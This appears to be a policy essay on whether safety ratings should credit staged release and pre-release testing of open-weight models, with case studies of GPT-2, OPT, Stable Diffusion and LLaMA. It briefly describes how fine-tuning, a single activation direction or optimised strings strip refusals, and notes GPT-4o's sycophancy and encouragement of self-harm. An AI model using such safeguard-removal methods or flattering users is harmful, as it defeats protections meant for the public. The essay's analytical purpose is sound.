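# Should safety ratings credit staged release and outside testing before open weights are published?

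## What would a rater be giving credit for?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how much priority it gives to different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests.

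Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so nobody outside the developer could rebuild the model from scratch. Calling these models "open source", as many people do, overstates what the developer has shared. For safety the weights matter most, because they are enough to repurpose the model. A licence can forbid certain uses but does little to stop them. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

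Before publishing a model's weights, some developers host the model for a while, limit it to approved researchers, or let outsiders test it. To decide whether these precautions should raise a developer's grade, organisations that score AI developers on safety first need to consider what publishing the weights changes.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit how often they use it, ban users, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar powers and adds that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can train that copy further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent with access to other software, and pass the result on, all without the developer knowing.

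In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

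Safeguards also hold up poorly once weights are published. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove the refusals. Researchers have tried to make removal harder, but Casper and colleagues judge that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when other teams attack them. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to strip safeguards or raise a dangerous ability. Even if a defence withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it.

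Not everyone can do this to the largest models, which need a lot of computing power to run and retrain. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

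The same freedom makes open weights valuable. Outside researchers can study a model's internals, defenders can run it on their own machines without sending data to a supplier, and small developers can build on it. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, calls these systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". So a rater has no reason to treat publication itself as a fault. The period before publication matters because, as Tse and colleagues describe, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can take them back afterwards.

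DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, has now written this into policy. TechNode reports in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that the company's December 2026 risk-management rules require separate assessments of hosted services and downloadable weights, and tests of any open-weight candidate without the hosted version's safeguards. ChinaTechNews adds in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) that approval for hosting does not carry over to the weights.

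### The steps that "staged release" lumps together

Staged release means making a model available in steps, with time between them. The term covers practices that have little in common besides the delay, and people often use it to include outside testing, which doesn't have to involve a delay.

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing smaller versions of a model before the largest, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. This gives others time to study a weaker version before the strongest is released. But their findings may not fully apply to the largest model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens with scale. If so, tests on the small version would understate the gap in the largest.

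In an API-first release, the developer hosts the model and publishes the weights later. Real users find uses the company did not foresee, and the developer can still ban people, fix faults or cancel publication. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the US developer Thinking Machines, describes an intermediate stage in which users train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. (The company sells such a service, Tinker.) This is closer to what people will do once they have the weights. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using this stage to learn would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still monitor it.

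Gated research access gives weights, or another form of special access, only to people the developer has approved. Özcan and colleagues compare it with biomedical collections such as the UK Biobank, which vet applicants and hold them to security standards. Gated access can produce evidence that a hosted chatbot cannot. Thinking Machines says that direct study of open weights revealed how shallow refusals are, since changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can be enough to remove them. But approved researchers who download the weights can leak them, so some developers may prefer a sandbox, where researchers work with the model without downloading it.

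A defender-first window is meant more for protection than for knowledge. Selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, get the model before the public does and use it to find and repair weaknesses. Commey (2026) states in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the defenders must have their protection in place before the weights come out and before attackers get a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them about the same ability.

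Developers also postpone launches outright, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model in the summer of 2025, citing safety concerns. A postponement gives the company time to run more tests and a chance to change its mind, but it provides no evidence to outsiders because they have nothing to examine.

Pre-release external access means letting people outside the developer test a model before its weights are public. It produces evidence from someone other than the developer, and if the tests come early enough, that evidence can still affect the release decision. Before publishing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines gave early access to four organisations. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

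A single release can combine several of these. For GLM-5.3, the Chinese developer Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This description comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, so it is the developer's own account. A rater using a scorecard with separate lines for gated access, hosting first and delay could credit the same few weeks three times.

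### Who tests and who rates

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test AI models. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 the institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the institute's findings with helping companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which is a much smaller role than having a vote on those decisions. Institutes in different countries also do different work. Özcan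 and colleagues contrast the British focus on frontier risks with Singapore's focus on particular applications.

Private evaluators are companies and non-profits that test models by arrangement with the developer, like the four that examined Inkling. Some have deep expertise in one kind of risk. They depend on the developer for access, and the developer often sets the terms on which they may publish.

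A safety rating is a published judgement of how well developers manage the risks of their models, usually given as a grade or a score in an index. The rater reads policies, test reports and model cards (the documents that accompany a release), and may also question the companies. The likely readers are people who cannot inspect a developer themselves, such as journalists, legislators, investors, business customers and engineers choosing an employer. A 2024 assessment by the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, found robust protocols at some companies and no structured safety framework at others. Özcan and colleagues add that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows the framework it has published. This is a particular problem for ratings, because a developer that wants a better grade will look for the easiest way to get one.

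### Marginal risk

The value of a precaution depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the risk that its release adds to what people can already do with other available models and tools. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) calls marginal risk central to many current risk analyses. If equally capable weights are already online, months of staged release protect against very little.

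Thinking Machines argued this way about Inkling. It compared the model with existing open-weight models, then repeated the comparison with helpful-only versions trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither comparison showed a material increase in risk, and the company published the weights.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. Zhang recounts that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already downloadable, scored about as well. The result looks alarming when the baseline is closed models, but the release changed much less when the baseline is those downloadable ones. The testers still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

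The baseline for marginal risk also changes over time. DeepSeek's policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model in an area can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats that model needs further analysis, mitigation and a committee's approval, and one that reaches the level of the leading closed models also needs documented evidence of a safety margin. Each time any developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, the bottom tier grows, so a model that needed committee approval in March may not need it in June. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even though each looks acceptable on its own, and a rater who considers only marginal risk will miss this.

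### Taking a step, learning from it, acting on it

Suppose a developer hosts a model for six weeks before publishing the weights but never looks at the usage records, so it learns nothing from the delay. Suppose another developer does look, finds that users are getting real help with break-ins, and publishes on the planned date anyway. Both can truthfully report a staged release, and a rater who gives credit for the step alone will score them the same as a developer who found the problem and held the weights back.

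Real cases are harder to judge, because the step is usually the easiest part to see. OpenAI's 2025 postponement was public, but the assessment behind it used the company's own framework, without external oversight. Thinking Machines described both the tests of Inkling and their results, which gave it no reason to change course.

Holding that last fact against the company would be a mistake. A rater who gave credit only for visible changes would penalise developers whose models passed, and would tempt others to send testers a poor early version so that they could be seen to fix it. Publishing as planned has to count as acting on evidence when the evidence supports it. For outsiders to recognise this, the developer needs a release gate, a condition stated in advance that the model must meet before the next stage. Thinking Machines accepts that access should widen only when the evidence supports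 it, and that the stages need not end in open weights. But it has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should halt progress. Until a developer settles this, its staged release is hard to distinguish from one that follows a fixed schedule.

DeepSeek's rules come closer to a gate, but they have gaps. For the middle tier, the company must consider a phased rollout, but it could decide against one and still comply. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the approving committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Future model cards must state which risks the company evaluated and why it chose to publish. However, according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the top tier, the documents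 a rater would most want to read.

Each step a developer takes before publishing weights raises two questions. The first is whether the step deserves credit because it reduces harm or improves the decision to publish. The second is whether someone outside the company can check that the step was carried out on the model people eventually downloaded, and before the developer had decided to publish.

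## What did GPT-2's staged release do, and what did it show?

The best-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Over the next nine months, OpenAI published larger and larger versions, let selected researchers study the full one, and reported the findings. Commey calls GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Much of the record is public, so GPT-2 is a good first case for a rater to examine.

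### From withholding to staging

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its samples on familiar subjects were reasonable. The company worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. So it published only the smallest version, with code for generating text, and withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

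OpenAI's February announcement did not mention staged release. The company called its decision to withhold the larger versions an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk. In May, OpenAI added the term "staged release" to the same post, published the next size up, and began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. It had made no commitment in February to publish anything larger, although people now remember the initial refusal and the later releases as a single plan.

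| 2019 | Largest version the public could download | Share of full size | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (124M) | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355M | About a quarter | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774M | Half | A report on the first six months and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B) | All | A detector for GPT-2 text and further findings from partners |

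(OpenAI first labelled the three smaller versions 117M, 345M and 762M, so older accounts use those figures.)

OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights 264 days after announcing the model. Commey compares this with four later releases. Three made their weights available on the day of the announcement, and the fourth did so eleven days later. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart. No standard interval exists, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Three months is enough for a survey or a detection experiment, but probably too short to see how people's habits change.

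OpenAI gave reasons for each stage. Its argument for releasing the 355M version in May was based on marginal risk. OpenAI judged that version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many groups could already train something similar. It also listed factors it had weighed, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might replicate the models, signs of misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. It did not say how much of any factor would have changed its decision.

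### What OpenAI and its partners did in the intervals

In August, OpenAI named four outside institutions that were analysing both the 774M version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University was studying how readily people fall for disinformation written by language models. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was examining whether detectors still work after someone trains the model further on specialised text. OpenAI also wrote a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models and published it for other organisations to reuse. OpenAI therefore gave selected researchers access to the full model while it released progressively larger versions to the public, and that research access produced much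 of the evidence.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell researchers, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their study, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August, 72% of one group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. To imitate a real disinformation operation, a person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show to readers. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's writing, and fewer readers would presumably find unselected text credible.

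Researchers at Cornell then surveyed people on text from different sizes of the model. The credibility scores, which OpenAI reported in November, were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355M version, 6.72 for the 774M version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. But the increase was small only relative to the 774M version, which OpenAI had itself published in August. The score had risen by 0.65 between 355M and 774M, more than three times as much, and the public saw that comparison only after the 774M weights were out. This is the build-up of small increases that Tse and colleagues warn about.

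The detection results were less reassuring. In August OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to catch most synthetic text while rarely flagging human writing. Suppose a website screens a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, with a detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 synthetic posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 990.

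By November OpenAI had a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI said this was not accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and data about where a text came from. It published the detector to help other researchers, while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

The Middlebury team trained versions of GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that these versions could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Detectors were not very accurate on this text either, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The work showed that misuse was possible but gave OpenAI little evidence about whether anyone was attempting it.

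OpenAI relied on monitoring to learn how people used GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) says that by August the company had found no malicious use and several beneficial ones, such as code completion and grammar help. In November OpenAI reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse. It conceded that it could not know of every threat. It also could not monitor downloaded copies, so its failure to find misuse is only weak evidence that none occurred.

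### Outsiders rebuild the largest model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to try to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept it private after people persuaded him not to publish.

His model was also much weaker than he had thought. He had let test data mix with training data, among other errors, and OpenAI helped him measure it properly. *Addendum* gives the corrected scores for predicting text, where lower is better. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47, although he had used at least as much hardware. He doubted that it wrote better text than the smallest GPT-2. Copying the published design evidently did not reproduce the performance, at least on a first attempt. But Leahy believed that he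 had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, got further. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried, and they published the weights. MIT Technology Review mentioned their version on 29 August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own model of that size.

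From then on, anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could download OpenGPT-2 instead. It may not have been a perfect substitute, since similar prediction scores do not guarantee equally persuasive text and Cornell did not survey readers about OpenGPT-2. But the case for withholding the original was now much weaker.

OpenAI had been trying to coordinate with groups that had replicated GPT-2. In August it said that it had spoken with more than five of them, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. It also said these conversations were hard because they involved proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Gokaslan and colleagues, for their part, tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions and did not succeed.

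Some developers held back, but this did not prevent a public copy of the large GPT-2 model, because only one team had to be willing to release one. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing the large model, and the team behind Grover staged its own release. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version about as large as the models already available.

In November OpenAI accepted that motivated actors can replicate language models without any release, as it had expected from the start. The nine months of staged release showed roughly what replication required: two students, $50,000, and about six months from the announcement. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

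### The objections, and how well they hold up

Many people thought the decision was a publicity stunt. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blames part of the uproar on how OpenAI briefed journalists, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Company representatives said they were more concerned about text generators as a class, but the headlines were about a machine too dangerous to release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* also reported the accusation of a publicity stunt, and noted that OpenAI had raised $1 billion from Microsoft by August.

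OpenAI may have staged the release out of caution, for publicity, or both, and outsiders have no good way to tell. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but doubted that it warranted the fanfare. A rater can instead judge what the company did with the time. OpenAI does reasonably well by that measure, because the partnerships and their results were real.

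Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, objected that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying it. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports both her objection and a reply from Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who were not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones and were considering giving vetted researchers access.

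OpenAI did provide that access, but only to four American institutions, which does little to address a complaint about people at the margins. The Brown replication also supports Anandkumar, because it showed that the delay held back researchers without $50,000 or a donation from Google but not well-funded propagandists.

Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly support this. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and training a detector on such text made it more accurate. But outside researchers did not need the weights to get the text, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May. They could not use the samples to retrain the full model and test whether detectors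 still worked, which was a serious gap because OpenAI had found that retraining made detection harder. Only partners could run that test on the original model.

Critics also complained that OpenAI had shown little evidence of danger. The February post reported strong results on capability. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, against a previous record of 99 (lower is better). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* emphasised this improvement in defending the decision. On harm, the February post listed possible misuses and described a generator of product reviews, but it did not measure how much GPT-2 would help a spammer or a propagandist.

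Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's post, still found the caution sensible. In Stanford CIS's *This AI is so good at writing*, he pointed to a new website of realistic fake faces, which someone could combine with fluent text to make believable bots. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which fast.ai published the day after the announcement, set out a case for release but took no position on whether OpenAI had been wrong.

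The objection is right about February, but if a company must prove harm before delaying a release, it will never delay in time to look for that harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the first step was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. That time gave OpenAI the Cornell and Middlebury studies, which replaced some speculation with moderately worrying measurements.

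Others valued GPT-2's staged release mainly as practice. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging achieved little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

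In a 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Clark looked back on the decision and compared it to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. According to an excerpt in *GPT2 five years on*, he had come to prefer a few policies that are good in any future over a confident bet on one model of risk. Applied to staged release, this favors steps that produce useful knowledge even if the feared harm never occurs.

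### Could any finding have stopped it?

In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version might change that plan. It did not say what kind of finding, or how much misuse, would be enough.

Most of the findings from the staged release could have supported a decision to wait. The Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt the model. The detector was 95% accurate, and OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would need at least 99.9% to be useful. Readers found the full model's text slightly more credible than the previous version's. OpenAI published the full model anyway. This broke no promise, because the company had never made release conditional on any of these results, including the detector reaching 99.9%.

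That leaves clear evidence of real misuse as the finding most likely to have stopped the staged release. It was also the hardest to obtain, for the same reasons the monitoring was weak. The 774M version had been public for less than three months, and a competent propagandist would have had no reason to reveal that they were using it.

By November, stopping the release would have achieved little, because OpenGPT-2 was available and other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI acknowledged those larger models and said it was continuing with its original plan so that the community would have a test case of a full staged release. This was an odd reason for taking the last step. If the final model added little to what people could already get, OpenAI could have published it as soon as this became clear. Wanting to complete a demonstration would not have justified publishing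 a model that was still dangerous.

On the most charitable reading, which is probably right, OpenAI thought the remaining risk was low and wanted the record to be complete. Its earlier conduct suggests that evidence mattered to it. It moved from withholding to staging in May, and it considered how far replication had progressed when it chose what to publish. But the evidence that visibly influenced OpenAI was about what other people could build, and it pushed the company towards release.

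The partners were in a weak position to change this. OpenAI selected them, and it alone decided what their results meant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that auditors in an ordinary staged release may seem at risk of losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets that access. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI punished anyone for unflattering results, and OpenAI itself reported the Middlebury findings. A neutral board would have made it easier for outsiders to believe that no one was punished.

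### What a rater could have credited

A rater in November 2019 could have confirmed without OpenAI's help that it had released GPT-2 in stages by size. OpenAI's posts announced each version, and anyone could download the weights and count the parameters. Commey recommends recording when each model is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when particular groups can actually use it. For GPT-2, the announcement and weight publication dates are easy to find. OpenAI offered no public hosted version during these months, though an outsider, Adam King, built a website where people could try the smaller models.

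The outside research also deserved credit, and the evidence for it was better than a company's word. OpenAI named the four institutions and their research questions in August, before it published the full model, so nobody could suspect it of inventing the partnerships afterwards. Cornell's researchers had published their first study in a magazine that OpenAI did not control. The sharing agreement was also public, but only as a template, which does not show what terms each partner signed.

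A rater would have had less basis for crediting OpenAI with acting on the results. The rater could have seen that OpenAI gave reasons at every stage, including findings that counted against release, but could not have found a condition that the full model had to meet. The rater also could not have confirmed that the partners studied the same checkpoint, or saved version, that the public received in November, or when the later Cornell scores reached the people making the decision. OpenAI described what its monitoring had found but published too little about its search methods for a rater to judge whether it would have noticed a spammer.

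## Do previews limited to approved researchers hold?

OpenAI chose the four institutions that studied the full GPT-2. Later developers invited applications instead, and some approved hundreds of applicants. Such a preview should get the model to people who will learn from it while keeping the weights away from everyone else. Two of the three best-known examples, which all date from 2022 and 2023, leaked within about a week.

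### From application to download

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories to apply for access. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, so this was also a staged release by size.

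Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an email address from a university or industrial laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. It checked each request by hand for consistency and accuracy, then sent successful applicants a download link. By 26 July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. That is roughly one approved entity for every seven requests, but the rejection rate can't be calculated from these figures because Meta was granting access gradually and one institution may have sent several requests.

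Everyone who downloaded the model had to accept Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), which allows only non-commercial research and forbids military, surveillance and biometric uses. The licence ends automatically if the holder breaks its terms, and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice. But no clause requires a former licensee to delete the weights, or a current one to store them securely or report any findings. Holders may also distribute the software for non-commercial research, although they cannot transfer the licence. Meta could therefore withdraw permission but could not recover the weights, and it would first have to find out that someone had broken the terms.

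Meta's restriction of OPT-175B to approved researchers seems to have held for at least ten months. When another Meta model leaked in March 2023, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Hardware may be part of the reason OPT-175B's restriction held, because Meta needed 16 data-centre processors to run the model and few people could have used a stolen copy.

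### Twelve days for Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Its developers first gave the weights only to academic researchers who asked for them, as a precaution against misuse, according to 80 Level. ActuIA reports that the London start-up Stability AI announced access for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public on 22 August.

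Stability AI had already decided to publish the model. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which opened the research preview, promised a public release "soon". The preview lasted twelve days, so it could prevent at most twelve days of misuse, and it prevented less than that. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan before its release, and that users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to 17 August.

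Stability AI probably learned more from its beta testers, who didn't need the weights to use the model, than from the approved researchers. More than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the company drew on data from these tests. The announcement lists two safeguards: a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removes unwanted images, with settings that users can easily change. It cites no study by the approved researchers, who had barely had time to complete one.

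The researchers also received a slightly different checkpoint, version 1.3, while the public received version 1.4, which was trained for a few more steps. The difference probably mattered little for safety, and Stability AI disclosed it. Without that disclosure, a rater would have had no reason to ask whether the researchers' findings applied to the published model.

### LLaMA leaks in a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised to decide on access case by case, for much the same groups as OPT. On 3 March, according to Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan. A torrent lets people copy files from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

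According to the GitHub user shawwn (2023), the leaker had also accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. The user wrote a script that used the link to download the files faster than the torrent. A personal link can help a developer trace a leak, but this one evidently worked for anyone who had it, so Meta had checked who received the link but not who used it.

Meta tried to contain the spread through copyright law. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove shawwn's repository. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories but could not remove the torrents. Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that Meta kept sharing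 LLaMA with approved researchers, and Fortune (2023) reports that the company did not intend to end its open research practices.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the result of the leak was worse than either full openness or full closure. Meserole told CyberScoop (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*) that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". After a leak, access limits mainly restrict people who respect the licence.

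In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and criticised Meta for apparently doing no meaningful risk assessment beforehand (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against a leak, and whether it had considered an API or a sandbox instead. A rater would want answers to the same questions. VentureBeat reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting. The same month, Meta was reportedly preparing a commercial version of the model.

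The leak may have done little harm. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that the release was not an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than existing open ones. By June a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better. His argument from marginal risk is reasonable, but it supports publishing LLaMA openly, because if he was right, restricting access could have prevented little harm. CyberScoop, however, described LLaMA at the time of the leak as the most powerful language model available to the public.

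### Each copy adds a chance of a leak

A preview that sends out weights fails if a single recipient leaks them. Suppose each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 2% with 20 recipients and 49% with 668, the number of entities Meta approved for OPT. Over five years, the chances rise to about 10% and 96%.

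Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it must vary with how much people want the model. Many of the 668 were whole institutions, where several people could have copied the files. Still, the calculation shows why careful vetting may not be enough for a large preview, since each approval raises *n* even if vetting lowers *p*.

Small previews can leak too. In early 2024, an employee of a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch confirmed the leak and said that Mistral had retrained the model to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had distributed it "quite openly". The copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but does not stop people from using the model.

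The same arithmetic applies to proposals to restrict access permanently. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers may one day have to limit some weights to verified parties. That restriction would have to hold for as long as the model is dangerous, not just until a wider release, as with a preview.

### Studying weights that stay on the developer's servers

When Meta launched OPT, it argued that an API lets the public use a large model but not investigate it properly, so only companies rich enough to train their own models could learn how to detect and reduce the harms. Blumenthal and Hawley partly agreed, writing that access to the full model allows kinds of research and testing that are harder with closed systems.

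Thinking Machines cites researchers who worked directly with open weights and found that a model's refusals depend heavily on the first few words of its answer, and that attackers can bypass those refusals with specially optimised strings of text. It also says that further training lets researchers estimate how capable a model could become in a dangerous field.

These discoveries support access to weights, but not necessarily a requirement that developers approve each researcher. Approval can exclude capable people whom a developer doesn't recognise. Meta prioritised OPT applicants with publications, so students like the two who rebuilt GPT-2 with no experience in language modelling might have waited a long time for access.

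Hosted access could give researchers much of what they need without sending them a copy of the weights. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted training service, users supply their own data and training procedure, including the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A host can also cut off someone's access, whereas Meta's licence for OPT gave it only a legal right to do so.

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that this design lets people do many kinds of machine-learning research without direct access to the model. AI companies could then let fewer of their own researchers handle sensitive weights, which would make theft less likely. The argument applies equally well to outside researchers. Redwood had early access to the product, so it was not a disinterested reviewer. Tinker's users showed that research through such a service is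 practical, but Tinker launched with models whose weights were already public, so nobody had much reason to try to steal them.

However, researchers need more than training access to find the single direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusals, because they have to observe and alter that activity. Thinking Machines therefore proposes offering vetted safety researchers "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internals, in addition to hosted training. It plans to publish criteria for access later. Until it does, a rater can credit it only for having a plan.

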